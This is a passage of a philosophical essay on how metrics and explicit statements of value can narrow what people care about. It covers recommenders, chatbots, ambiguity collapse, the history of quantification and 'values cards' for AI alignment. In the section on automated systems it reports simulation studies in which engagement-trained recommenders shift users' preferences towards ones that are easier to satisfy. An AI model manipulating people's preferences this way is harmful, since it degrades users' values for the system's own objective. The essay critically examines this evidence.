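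Buckareff discusses a similar objection to practical induction, that the drinker may only be predicting that he will enjoy another Guinness and combining this prediction with a desire for beer he already had. Millgram answers that people constantly enter new areas of life in which they have no existing desire to combine with what they learn, so they have to learn from experience what to want. Buckareff isn't sure this answer succeeds. The wish to enjoy oneself does seem general enough to cover most new drinks and hobbies, but it covers parenthood less well, because parents come to care about a child for the child's sake, often giving up some of their own enjoyment. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* uses adoption as an example of a big decision that might change a person's values, and says such decisions cause trouble for the usual ways of choosing.

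The tailoring argument, like the argument for value collapse, still holds even if enjoyment is a fixed final value. If final values can change for the better, a climber whose values have been captured by a metric may also miss a value she would have been glad to acquire.

### Discovering what an activity is worth

It is still unclear what could make a change in final values an improvement. Callard approaches this through a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's existing values, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, she seems to have acquired it by accident or through other people's influence, so she hasn't changed herself.

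Callard's solution is that people can act on an inkling. A visitor to Osaka eats remarkable food and senses that there is more to it than he can yet taste. He spends years learning to make finer distinctions, without knowing exactly what he will come to appreciate. Callard calls this aspiration. The visitor's old values didn't commit him to it, and it didn't simply happen to him either. An aspirant measures his progress by the values of the person he is trying to become, which he understands only dimly at first.

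The philosopher Talbot Brewer, whose book *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009) influenced Nguyen, explains that the worth of an activity is often obscure to beginners, who need a long immersion in it to see what it offers. A person's idea of what an activity is for affects how she does it, and doing it differently shows her more about what it is for. A climber who looks for graceful movement climbs differently from one who wants a higher grade, and so has different things to notice.

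This loop can also make writing less rewarding for the forum writer. Once he writes for votes, he picks topics on which most readers already agree with him, and he rarely struggles with a question he can't answer. That struggle was much of what made writing worthwhile. He has changed the activity as well as his reason for doing it, so he may not find its old rewards if he looks for them on a free afternoon.

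But Callard's standard alone can't show that he is worse off. He might look back and say that he was naive when he joined and now understands what forums are really for. If the later self always has the authority to judge such a change, it has that authority even when a metric has captured his values.

Unlike an aspirant, who thinks her appreciation is incomplete and works to improve it, the forum writer wasn't trying to learn anything. He understood a vote total completely on the first day, and three years of pursuing it have not deepened his understanding of why it is worth having. People don't usually set out to care about such a number for its own sake. His change fits the second half of Strawson's dilemma, in which people change without having changed themselves. The change may still have been good, since people can be lucky, but he lacks the reason to trust it that years of learning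 would give an aspirant.

Metrics can also help aspirants, people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully hold. Callard thinks an aspirant's reasons have two sides, one that makes sense to her now and another that she will fully see only later. A beginning rock climber can't yet love elegant movement, but she can want to climb the next grade. The grade keeps her climbing until she can enjoy something better. It does harm if she can already enjoy the movement but still attends only to the grade.

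### Theories of what makes a life go well

Nguyen tries not to depend on any particular theory of well-being. He talks about flourishing and, for readers who dislike the word, rephrases the point in terms of a more positive emotional life. But philosophers disagree about what is good for a person, and their theories imply different conclusions about how well off a walker is once a metric has captured their values.

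According to a present-desire theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they now want. On an idealized-desire theory, their lives go well to the extent that they get what they would want if they were fully informed and had vividly experienced the alternatives. On an objective theory, some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. In the table, the walker reaches her step goal and is happy with it.

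| What her step goal leads her to miss | Present desires | Idealized desires | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancing, which she has never tried and would love | No loss | Loss | Loss, if dancing offers one of these goods |
| Dancing, which would bore her however well she knew it | No loss | No loss | Loss only if it would be good for her without being enjoyable |
| Dinners with friends, which she wouldn't miss even on full reflection | No loss | No loss | Loss |

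According to present-desire theories, value collapse does almost no harm, since nobody has a present desire for a good she has never thought of. A painful knee can still count against someone's step goal if she wants the pain to stop. Millgram thinks these theories start from a mistake. He calls "I want it!" a childish reason in the strictest sense. If a small child badly wants to throw her food, her parents don't conclude that there is a good reason to throw it. He says a desire is only a person's view of what is important at the moment, and she can find out that she was wrong.

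Idealized-desire theories fit the tailoring argument best, because practical induction is a slow way of getting some of the experience they require. They also explain why value collapse would be worse than an ordinary mistake, since it keeps people from the evidence that would change their minds. But it is unclear where the idealizing should begin. If we imagine giving every relevant experience to the forum writer as he is now, he might interpret it all in terms of votes and still want votes at the end, though he might not if we began with him as he was before he joined. The theory needs a reason to prefer one starting point, which brings back the question of why his earlier values should have more authority.

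Objective theories avoid that difficulty. If art and friendship are good for everyone, John and Shelley lost something by missing them, however delighted they were with their holiday. But a critic then has to defend the list of goods to people who sincerely don't care about them. The metric also matters less on these theories, because a couple who skipped the opera to watch television would have lost as much.

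Whichever of these theories is right, Nguyen's relative lost the holiday she had looked forward to. When a metric captures someone's values, part of the loss may fall on people who never adopted the metric.

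## What automated systems add

A step counter shows its wearer a number, and she decides how to respond. A video site also records numbers, such as how long a viewer watched each clip, but its software uses them to select what she sees next. An automated system could therefore narrow someone's experience even if she would gladly pay attention to other things. Dylan White and Nora Ammann, both discussed earlier, apply the idea of value collapse to such systems.

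### The control argument

White writes about "automated influence", Claire Benn and Seth Lazar's term for using AI to collect data about people and then target them with content meant to shape their behaviour. It covers targeted advertisements, recommended videos and the order of search results.

Critics usually complain that these systems take control of people's attention. Few spell out the argument, so White reconstructs it as follows. Some stimuli capture attention automatically, and people can't prevent this. Designers of apps and advertisements exploit this fact, and a sustained loss of control over one's attention is harmful. Two philosophers who argue along these lines quote the comedian Esther Povitsky, who says she opens a book, blacks out and finds herself on Instagram.

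White first objects to the argument's assumption that attention either follows a person's current goals or goes to whatever is most conspicuous. Psychologists have found other influences, including emotions, past rewards and long practice at ignoring something. Such practice may partly explain why the click rate on banner advertisements fell from 44 percent when they first appeared in 1994 to less than 1 percent now.

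White also objects that much targeted advertising fails. Most of the figures come from Tim Hwang's book *Subprime Attention Crisis*. In a 2009 study, about 8 percent of users accounted for 85 percent of clicks on advertisements. Most clicks come from loyal customers, who would probably have bought the product anyway. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people between 20 and 40. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or made by bots.

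### Engagement data and advertisements

White thinks automated influence does harm all the same, by changing what people value, and describes this at two levels.

Automated systems add data collection. A company can sell attention only if it can measure it, so platforms count likes, clicks and views. Developers of mental health apps often judge success by how often and how long people use the app. Usage doesn't measure how users felt or whether their lives improved, and someone who recovers and deletes the app will look like a failure. Users see some of these figures too. A woman who joined Twitter to make friends may start to judge her social life by her follower count, and then lose the motivation to look for friendship that the count doesn't measure.

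White says that what the company values about users and what users come to value are ultimately the same thin metrics. This conflates two problems. A company can have a very poor picture of a user without any change in the user's values, and users can't adopt a metric they never see as their own value. The metric can still affect them indirectly, through what the company decides to show them.

The other level is the delivery of content. Advertisers link products to things that money can't directly buy, such as friendship or esteem. Nike might advertise to keep its shoes associated with being cool, and Apple to associate its computers with professional success. White argues that these rich values then shrink to owning the product, and that an advertisement "need not lead to a click or a sale" to have this effect. The influence on any one person may be slight, but a few platforms reach nearly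 everyone, and once enough people believe that Nikes are cool, wearing them makes someone cooler.

This is a looser use of Nguyen's idea, and the argument works much better for follower counts than for shoes. Being cool has no fixed criteria, even for a devoted Nike customer, so it lacks the sharp boundary that is supposed to close off attention.

### Whether White's evidence favours value collapse

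The advertising figures are good evidence that advertisers don't control what people buy. They are much weaker evidence about attention, because an app can keep someone using it for three hours even if she ignores every advertisement. Povitsky complained about lost reading time, and she could make the same complaint if she had never bought anything through Instagram.

The same figures are also a problem for White's alternative. If most people barely notice advertisements, it is harder to see how advertisements reshape their idea of success. White may be right that brand advertising works slowly and without clicks, but then low click rates are only compatible with the value account and don't support it. That would require evidence that people who saw the advertisements came to think differently about success or friendship, and White offers none.

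White's main psychological evidence is the experiment in which people couldn't fully ignore a colour that had once earned them money. It has a similar problem, because a defender of the control argument could accept the result, replace "conspicuous" with "previously rewarded", and keep the rest of the argument.

Two other studies that White cites are more relevant because they are about changing preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh, and separately Carroll and colleagues, found that a recommender trained to keep people engaged over a long period can improve its results by shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Both studies used simulated users, so they show that the incentive exists but don't measure how far real people's preferences move.

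White's evidence weakens the control argument as applied to shopping, but does little to show that value collapse is the better explanation. The two accounts do predict different behavior. If Povitsky has only lost control of her attention, she should go back to her books when her phone breaks, whereas if her values have collapsed, she will have no particular wish to read even when she has the time.

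### Job applicants and a new hobby

Ammann argues that AI will weaken people's capacity to correct mistakes in the values they state ("error metabolism") by optimizing more strongly for criteria that people have already written down and by applying such criteria to more areas of life.

Her example of stronger optimization is a firm that uses AI to screen job applications. A human screener might come across a candidate who doesn't fit the criteria but has a quality nobody thought to list, and the firm might then revise its idea of the job. Software that applies the criteria more faithfully will also screen out more of the candidates who don't fit them.

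Suppose 20 of the applicants fail the listed criteria but have a valuable quality that isn't on the list. A human screener who, out of curiosity or carelessness, lets through one in ten such applicants would have an 88 percent chance of passing on at least one of the 20. Software that lets through one in a thousand would have a 2 percent chance. With the software, the firm would get candidates who match its list more closely, but would almost never meet anyone who made it question the list. Ammann expects this to get worse as firms let software make more of the decision, since fewer people will look at the applications it rejects.

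She allows that designers could build in a safeguard. A firm could, for example, ask a language model to pick out the applications that the firm's criteria handle badly. A tired recruiter with 500 CVs to read may also be as rigid as any software, so the comparison depends a good deal on the recruiter and the software.

Ammann illustrates how AI could carry fixed criteria into private life by imagining George, who asks an AI assistant what hobby to take up or what community to join. If the assistant works from a fixed set of values he supposedly already has, or aims to make him more predictable, he is less likely to come across something truly new to him. For example, such an assistant might recommend other strategy games to a chess player and never mention the local choir.

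However, George's friends might also have thought of him as a chess player, and an assistant that knows about thousands of hobbies could easily suggest the choir if he asked for something unlike anything he had tried. The danger seems greater if he also consults the same assistant about books, friends and work, because its wrong idea of him could then affect most of what he tries, whereas a friend's affects one conversation.

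Ammann doesn't think technology has to have this effect. She asks whether people could design machines that strengthen their ability to develop and refine their values, and imagines future assistants helping people work out which values they endorse on reflection. She quotes the philosopher Swierstra's remark that technology can easily lead to better morals, and questions only the word "easily". But she sees the exploitation of people's changeable values as more imminent.

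### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a similarly named problem that concerns the meanings of words. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has to apply a term with several legitimate meanings and settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what they meant by it.

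A hiring manager might ask a model which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" could mean productive, good with colleagues or able to lead. The model may simply name someone, and the manager may believe she is deferring to an objective assessment. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a state law prohibited because they depict "sex acts". Parts of the Bible are a borderline case, but a yes or no from the model doesn't show that. An insurance dispute depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and an American judge, Kevin Newsom, asked a model that question.

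Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the risks by where they arise. People may lose practice at deliberating, or act on a meaning they wouldn't have chosen. If millions of people consult a few similar models, one meaning can displace the others across a society. People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms all the time, but a judge has to give reasons that others can challenge on appeal, while a model's answer is easy to get, confidently worded and usually comes with no such procedure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't object to every choice of a single meaning, and they don't measure how often the harms occur.

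The paper draws on Nguyen's account of value capture, especially its example of law school applicants who adopted a ranking's definition of "best". Value collapse happens gradually to a person who holds an explicit value, whereas ambiguity collapse can happen in a single answer to someone whose values remain rich. Fixed, explicit criteria cause value collapse, but the hiring manager's problem is partly that she can't see which criteria the model used, so she can't object to them.

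Ambiguity collapse could still lead to value collapse. A manager who relies on the model for ten years will mostly meet applicants who are "qualified" in the model's sense, and may forget that she once meant something else by it.

Designers can also use models to expose ambiguity in written rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy, because the disagreement suggests that the wording needs work. This is a modest example of what Ammann hopes for, since it helps people find the gaps in a rule they have written.

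### Field studies of recommenders

Recent field studies measure what people read and watch, which is only indirect evidence about what they value. On the whole, these studies don't show the narrowing that critics fear.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched *The Washington Post*'s site in autumn 2024. Some saw only the usual results, and others also saw an AI-written answer above them. The researchers measured topic breadth as the number of equally represented topics that would give the same spread. This number was 4.58 for readers with ordinary search and 5.55 for readers with AI answers.

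That comparison counts every answer displayed, whether or not anyone read it. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, they found no significant difference in how concentrated each reader's topics were. The AI answers showed people more topics, but the articles people chose to open covered about as wide a range as before.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, which Netflix ran on 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers kept the same recommendation software throughout, while others received each improvement as it came out. The improvements led people to play 1.2 percent more distinct titles and made overall viewing 1.2 percent less concentrated on the biggest hits, although people also relied on recommendations slightly more. Moderately popular titles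 gained the most, and obscure ones hardly gained at all.

All the researchers worked for Netflix. They compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, so the result doesn't show what people would watch without recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewing to estimate that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16 percent and barely increase diversity. But a count of titles is a crude measure of interests, since someone who watches more titles than last year may be watching only crime dramas.

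Older results conflict on whether recommenders narrow what people choose. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that recommenders can widen what individuals explore while concentrating demand across the whole audience. A study of total sales could therefore find narrowing even though each customer's interests had broadened.

A 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video platform came closest to the loop Nguyen describes, though the loop was in the software. The platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users whose feeds could include the promoted clips with 100,000 whose feeds worked as usual. Late-night use rose 14.75 percent in the first group during the campaign, and overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

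Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender having rarely shown some users celebrity videos, which left it with little evidence that they liked them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the feed changed. These users' interests had been wider than their feeds, which is a reason not to infer someone's values from what a platform shows her. The correction is also slightly discouraging, because it taught the platform how to keep people up later.

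### Field studies of assistants

Conversations with chatbots can apparently change what people value, and Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that the effect outlasts the conversation. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a test in which people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that had a built-in moral outlook, then answered them alone two weeks later. But a person can change her mind about a dilemma without becoming less open to other considerations.

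In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspected that chatbots narrow the range of people's views by learning those views and repeating them back. To test this, they measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using a year of conversations from a public chatbot site with about 167,000 users. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when the site switched to newer versions of either model. Among the heaviest users, all six tests for a lasting effect on individuals pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage. People's messages may also reflect what they find chatbots useful for more than what they care about.

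The largest study of assistants, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Severe cases of users handing their moral judgements over to the assistant made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study detected no signs that users had actually made judgements at odds with their own values, but it did find distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent.

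This null result is weak evidence against value collapse. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, and they relied on signs such as expressions of regret, which a person whose values had collapsed would have no reason to give. User ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which they were handing over their judgement.

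## The case for stating and measuring values

People can also lose a great deal by refusing to state or measure what they care about. Nguyen accepts this for projects such as cutting carbon emissions, where millions of people need the same target. Other writers, most of whom aren't replying to him, go further, arguing that numbers and explicit statements often help people see what matters.

### Judgement informed by numbers

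The philosopher Richard Chappell criticises the "all or nothing" view that, in ethics, people must either follow a simple formula wherever it leads or dismiss calculation as irrelevant. He thinks both are mistakes, and recommends good judgement that takes quantities into account.

His example is a donor who could spend $50,000 on training one guide dog or on restoring the sight of a thousand people with trachoma, an eye infection, at $50 each. A donor who goes by feeling may well choose the dog, because she can picture it with its owner but can't picture a thousand patients. The figures are rough, and trachoma surgery more often prevents further sight loss than restores sight. But if a comparable benefit cost $500, the money would still help a hundred people. When the difference is this large, even a poor estimate can correct a choice based on feeling.

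Chappell is equally firm that some calculations should be ignored. If someone presented a calculation in favour of committing a murder, he would suspect an error even before finding one, as anyone would with a proof that 1 = 0.

One objection is that numbers lose their qualifications as people repeat them, as happened with the Human Development Index. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2022 that one malaria charity saved a life for about $5,500 on average. GiveWell explains its uncertainty at length, but people pass on the figure alone. Chappell sees nothing wrong with repeating the figure this way, since a best estimate doesn't imply certainty. It doesn't, but it still creates expectations when given without its uncertainty. A customer whose mechanic estimates $1,000 won't be shocked by a bill for $1,200 but will feel misled by one for $2,000.

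Nguyen's stronger reply is that people trust information more just because it comes as a number, and that this wrongs those who can't put what they know in that form. A nurse may know that patients avoid the local clinic because the staff humiliate them. If a funder compares her account with a costed plan for new equipment, the plan has an unearned advantage. Chappell could agree, since good judgement would include listening to the nurse. His position is close to Nguyen's idea of a controlled proxy, and they differ mainly in which mistake worries them more. Chappell thinks it is easier to go wrong by refusing to consider numbers at all, and he challenges critics to describe a better way of deciding.

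The deeper disagreement may be about whether the things a donor compares belong on one scale. Some critics of calculated giving say that helping people is many different things with no common measure. Chappell answers that helping a homeless person nearby and helping a stranger abroad express the same value, and that the first only has a stronger emotional pull. This is convincing if both people are going blind, but less so if one is going blind and the other has nobody to talk to. A donor who has decided that helping means adding years of healthy life can dismiss a befriending scheme without looking into it, even if she judges quantities well, and value collapse could begin this way.

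### The measurable and the ambitious

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, has a version of this dispute. *The Allure of the Measurable*, a post on the movement's forum, compares handing out mosquito nets with reforming a country's health system. The effect of the nets is easy to measure, because researchers can record malaria rates before and after. Reform might prevent malaria and the next disease too, but it would take years, and it would be hard to tell which benefits it had caused. The post argues that the movement will nearly always choose the nets, and so may favor work with measurable results over work that would do the most good.

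This confuses measurement with expected value. Measurement records what has happened, whereas an expected value multiplies the size of a possible benefit by its probability, and people can estimate one for something nobody has measured. Suppose that $5.5 million buys enough nets to save 1,000 lives, and that the same sum spent on reform has a 5 percent chance of saving 30,000. The expected number of lives saved by reform is 0.05 × 30,000 = 1,500, so this calculation favours the option that is harder to measure. If the chance is only 3 percent, the expected number is 900 and the nets are the better choice. The calculation shows the donor that her decision depends on reform's chance of success, but she still has to judge that chance herself, because nobody has a reliable way to tell 3 percent from 5 percent here.

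The post also cautions against relying on expected value, which can make a project with a 99.9 percent chance of failure look rational. This is in tension with its call for more ambition, since ambitious projects usually fail. It proposes dividing a fund, with perhaps 70 percent for proven programmes and 30 percent for risky attempts at systemic change.

An employee of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, agreed that the movement has a conservative streak and expects anyone with a proposal to be able to win a debate against every critic, but added that much of its work is unlike distributing mosquito nets. Efforts to make advanced AI safe have no long record of similar work to study, and a group that brings lawsuits on behalf of chickens has only a few cases to judge itself by. So the movement as a whole doesn't seem to have chosen its work only by what can be measured, though particular donors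 may have.

The best reply from Nguyen's side is that setting money aside protects unmeasured projects only if the people spending it can recognise a kind of success they didn't expect. If they have to report lives saved after three years, they will probably choose projects similar to nets, although the division does at least ensure that somebody in the organisation keeps meeting the nurse.

### Numbers as protection against favouritism

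Porter's (1996) history of quantification, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, contains a political defence of numbers. Porter argues that people insist on impersonal rules when they don't trust one another. A government could appoint experts to decide how much tax each citizen should pay, and they might do a better job than the rules. But taxpayers would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power, so governments rely on written tax codes that run to many volumes.

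His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and rarely examined its calculations closely. From 1936, the law allowed a flood-control project only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. This gave electricity companies and railways, which disliked competition from public works, figures to challenge. They made the Corps explain how it forecast freight traffic and why it assumed a particular interest rate. They won few of these disputes, but the Corps found it much harder to defend decisions that rested only on its own discretion.

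The Corps also fought another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over who should build a dam on the Kings River in California. The decision was supposed to depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control, but each agency counted benefits in its own way and they got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. A number gives outsiders little protection if each agency can choose how to calculate it. The dispute helped push the agencies towards a shared method that other people could inspect, which protects outsiders better.

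People who already have discretion often benefit when the criteria for evaluation stay unstated. *book review trust in numbers* (2024), a blog post, quotes Porter's account of life insurers who told a parliamentary committee that a sound company depends on "judgment and discretion" and that uniform rules from the state might produce "uniform errors". They may have been right, but their customers couldn't check how a company used its discretion. In the 1920s and 1930s, when regulators wanted standardized accounts, leaders of the American accounting profession similarly argued that figures alone could mislead and that investors would do better to rely on accountants' judgment. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, and the accountants lost that status when the regulators overruled them.

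Unstated criteria can hide worse things than self-interest, such as discrimination. In the early 1920s Harvard admitted students largely on academic results, and the number of Jewish students was rising. The sociologist Jerome Karabel describes in *The Chosen* (2005) how the university's president tried to reduce it. After an open quota failed, the college gave more weight to applicants' "character", which no one had to define. The Jewish share of the entering class fell from over a quarter in 1925 to roughly 15 percent within several years. "Character" is a rich value, and its vagueness made it useful for discrimination because a rejected applicant could challenge an exam mark far more easily than a judgment of his character.

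Nguyen can reply that a metric may restrain officials without becoming anyone's personal goal. An exam mark can limit what an admissions committee does while the applicants go on reading history for pleasure. He recommends "value federalism", in which people would pursue some values at the largest scale, where the benefits of sameness outweigh the drawbacks, and keep others for small communities or for themselves. The analogy is with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. This reply meets most of the political argument, because people mainly need protection from officials, employers and judges. It is harder to apply to the applicants, who know what the committee counts and have years to come to care about it.

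Numbers can also give power to new people. UCLA's *Theodore Porter*, a page about the historian's work, describes quantification as always partly a matter of administration, and so of power. Detailed tax rules favor people who can pay an accountant to find the loopholes. Still, somebody has to choose the criteria whether or not they are published, and publishing them lets outsiders argue with the choice.

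### What temperature suggests about values

Measurement can also improve people's idea of the thing they measure. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, shows in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how this happened with heat. The first investigators wanted to know the temperature but could see only the height of a fluid in a tube. They needed a rule for converting height to temperature, but they couldn't check the rule without already knowing the temperature. The choice of fluid mattered, because thermometers that all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water can disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one will read about 44 and a water one about 26.

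Investigators first judged temperature by touch. Simple instruments without a numbered scale rose in things that felt hot and fell in things that felt cold, which gave people a reason to trust them. People then used the instruments to correct touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, and people accepted that their hands had misled them.

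In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming much about heat, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat, and physicists used the theory to correct even the air thermometer. Hasok Chang calls this "epistemic iteration". At each stage, people start from a standard they can't fully justify and use it to build a better one. They may then use the better one to find errors in the first.

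Something similar can happen with values. A father feels he spends plenty of time with his son, keeps a diary for a month, and finds that he was home on six evenings. He may decide he has been neglecting the boy, or he may realise that they talk mostly in the car and that evenings were the wrong thing to count. Either way, counting has improved his idea of what it means to be a good father.

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that no single theory or measure of well-being suits every purpose, and that researchers need separate accounts for groups such as young children or people caring for a sick relative. She also criticises psychologists for relying too much on statistical checks, such as whether the answers to a questionnaire correlate with one another, because a questionnaire can pass them and still leave out something essential.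 She wants researchers to state the value judgements behind a measure and discuss them with the people it concerns. She and Mark Fabian later described a project of this kind with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship. People who had lived through hardship worked with the charity's staff and with researchers on what thriving should mean in that context.

Unlike temperature, a value can change when someone starts measuring it. Counting steps, for example, can change how much a person enjoys walking. The investigators also kept their sense of touch while they improved their thermometers, whereas a person in value collapse loses the equivalent of that sense. Repeated correction works only if people keep using their earlier, vaguer standard long enough to catch the new one's mistakes.

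Measures of well-being may never converge on one scale, as good thermometers did. For example, higher income tends to be more strongly associated with life satisfaction than with better daily moods. Both measures could be sound, because satisfaction and mood may be different goods. This fits Alexandrova's view that well-being needs several measures. A shared scale also has almost no drawbacks for temperature, because the physics is the same for everyone, whereas different climbers flourish under quite different goals.

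The comparison therefore holds for people who can still revise their measure. The father can start counting car journeys, but someone who wears a Fitbit can't change how it counts, so her experience can't improve the measure.

### Values as patterns of attention

A group led by Joe Edelman at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, wants to state values explicitly without turning them into metrics, so that AI systems have something better to follow than users' clicks and instructions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most used people's preferences instead of defining "value".

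Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define a value by what a person pays attention to when she makes a certain kind of choice, leaving out anything that matters to her only as a means. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and look for a place where the two can talk intimately. Only the second expresses a value, because intimacy is part of what she cherishes in friendship. The paper presents each value on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to.

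Their cards for honesty show what this adds to a single word. Suppose Ana's friend has written a novel and asks her for an honest opinion, but Ana found the middle chapters slow. The table summarises three of the cards and adds what Ana might say if she lived by each.

| Card | What its holder attends to | What Ana might say |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Exchange | Exact wording, telling detail, the limits of her own perspective, chances for the other person to contribute | "I lost the sister's story around chapter nine, but I rarely read family sagas. What did you want those chapters to do?" |
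| Epistemic Humility | Doubts about her evidence, the line between fact and speculation, reasons to change her mind | "I put it down twice. Other readers might not, so ask a few more before you cut anything." |
| Embodied Authenticity | Whether her words feel true as she says them, and chances to speak from the heart despite the risk | "I was about to say I loved it all, and I didn't. The middle disappointed me." |

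A promise to "be honest" wouldn't have told Ana which of the three replies to give, because all three are honest. The cards are much more specific, but they aren't metrics, because two people could follow the same card well and say different things, and neither could count her successes.

Klingefjord and his co-authors tried the method on 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and politics. A chatbot interviewed each person about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking an AI system for advice about an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. About 97 percent of participants ended up with a card.

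Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers defined one value as wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value might clarify what was really important about the old one, or balance the old one against something else. Where most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers linked the two values, producing a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links.

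They ranked the values with PageRank, which was first used to rank web pages and passes support along the links. Suppose that people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B. A simple count gives B and C one link each. PageRank also credits C with some of the support that B received, and with the usual settings C scores about 1.4 times as high as B. In the abortion case, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

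About 89 percent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but the agreement about wisdom is weaker evidence. A language model wrote the stories, and the researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain. They acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. Participants might have agreed as readily with a well-written story about a change in the opposite direction.

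*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the cards as part of a wider family of "thick models of value". A thick model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts sentences without deciding what anyone says. It might require a value to be more than a means to something else, to come from a real practice, or to improve on an earlier value.

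They contrast this with two common approaches. A record of preferences shows that someone put her career before her friends, but not whether she was ambitious or under pressure. Plain text such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what an AI system should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. They also warn that AI assistants could cause value collapse by steering people towards thin goals. If a user says she wants to live healthily, they want the assistant to ask what she means. It might learn that she wants vitality and joy in moving rather than better blood test results. They describe their own approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

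### Whether the cards escape value collapse

Nguyen's argument covers mission statements as well as metrics, and a values card is at least as explicit as most mission statements, so a card isn't exempt just because it has no numbers.

The cards limit attention much less sharply than metrics do. A step count doesn't include canoeing, but a card about looking for joy in movement might lead a walker to try it. Some entries on the cards direct attention to things the holder doesn't yet know. Ana's Honest Exchange card, for example, includes making room for her friend's view, and her friend may say something that changes Ana's idea of honesty. The card resembles the "Yes, and" rule in improvised comedy in this respect.

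But any list leaves things out. Nothing on that card prompts Ana to notice that her friend is close to giving up writing and needs encouragement more than criticism. If Ana treats the card as complete, she could become a precise, curious and rather unkind reader. The moral graph gives her some protection, because it presents every value as something a wiser one might replace and shows her other people's cards. After the trial, 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about what others valued. But reading about a value is a poor substitute for living by it. Klingefjord and colleagues count it as a strength that people could judge a change in values without having lived through it, but on Millgram's account of how people learn what suits them, this is a reason for doubt.

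Value swamping returns at scale. Nguyen doubts that any large deliberation preserves everything its participants know, even when they all take part willingly. A link in the graph needs majority support, so a value that makes sense only to people with an unusual history is unlikely to rank highly, even if it is right for them. The researchers reduce this problem by tying each link to a situation, such as advising someone in distress, but voters still have to understand both values from a page of text.

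Slides from a Topos Institute seminar make a more basic objection. They contrast values, which people "have", rank and edit, with caring, which people do, and argue that focusing on values easily leads to maximizing. This seems too pessimistic about a person using a card as a reminder, but it is a better objection to the cards' ultimate purpose. Klingefjord and his co-authors want the moral graph to supply an objective that developers can optimize when they train an AI model. Training would then have to score the model's answers by how well they fit a card, and that score is a metric even if Ana never sees it.

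In the University of Oslo notice, Nguyen suggests that people approach values playfully or aesthetically and avoid stating them so crisply. That might suit Ana, but it would be little use to an applicant who wants to know why they were rejected. For Ana, the test is whether she still notices, after a year of living by the card, when a friend needs something that isn't on the list.

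## Using a metric without letting it take over

The simplest way to stop a metric from taking over is a regular check like the one Ana's card needs after a year. Nguyen's controlled proxy works this way, and whether it succeeds depends almost entirely on what the person compares the metric with.

### A review of the step count

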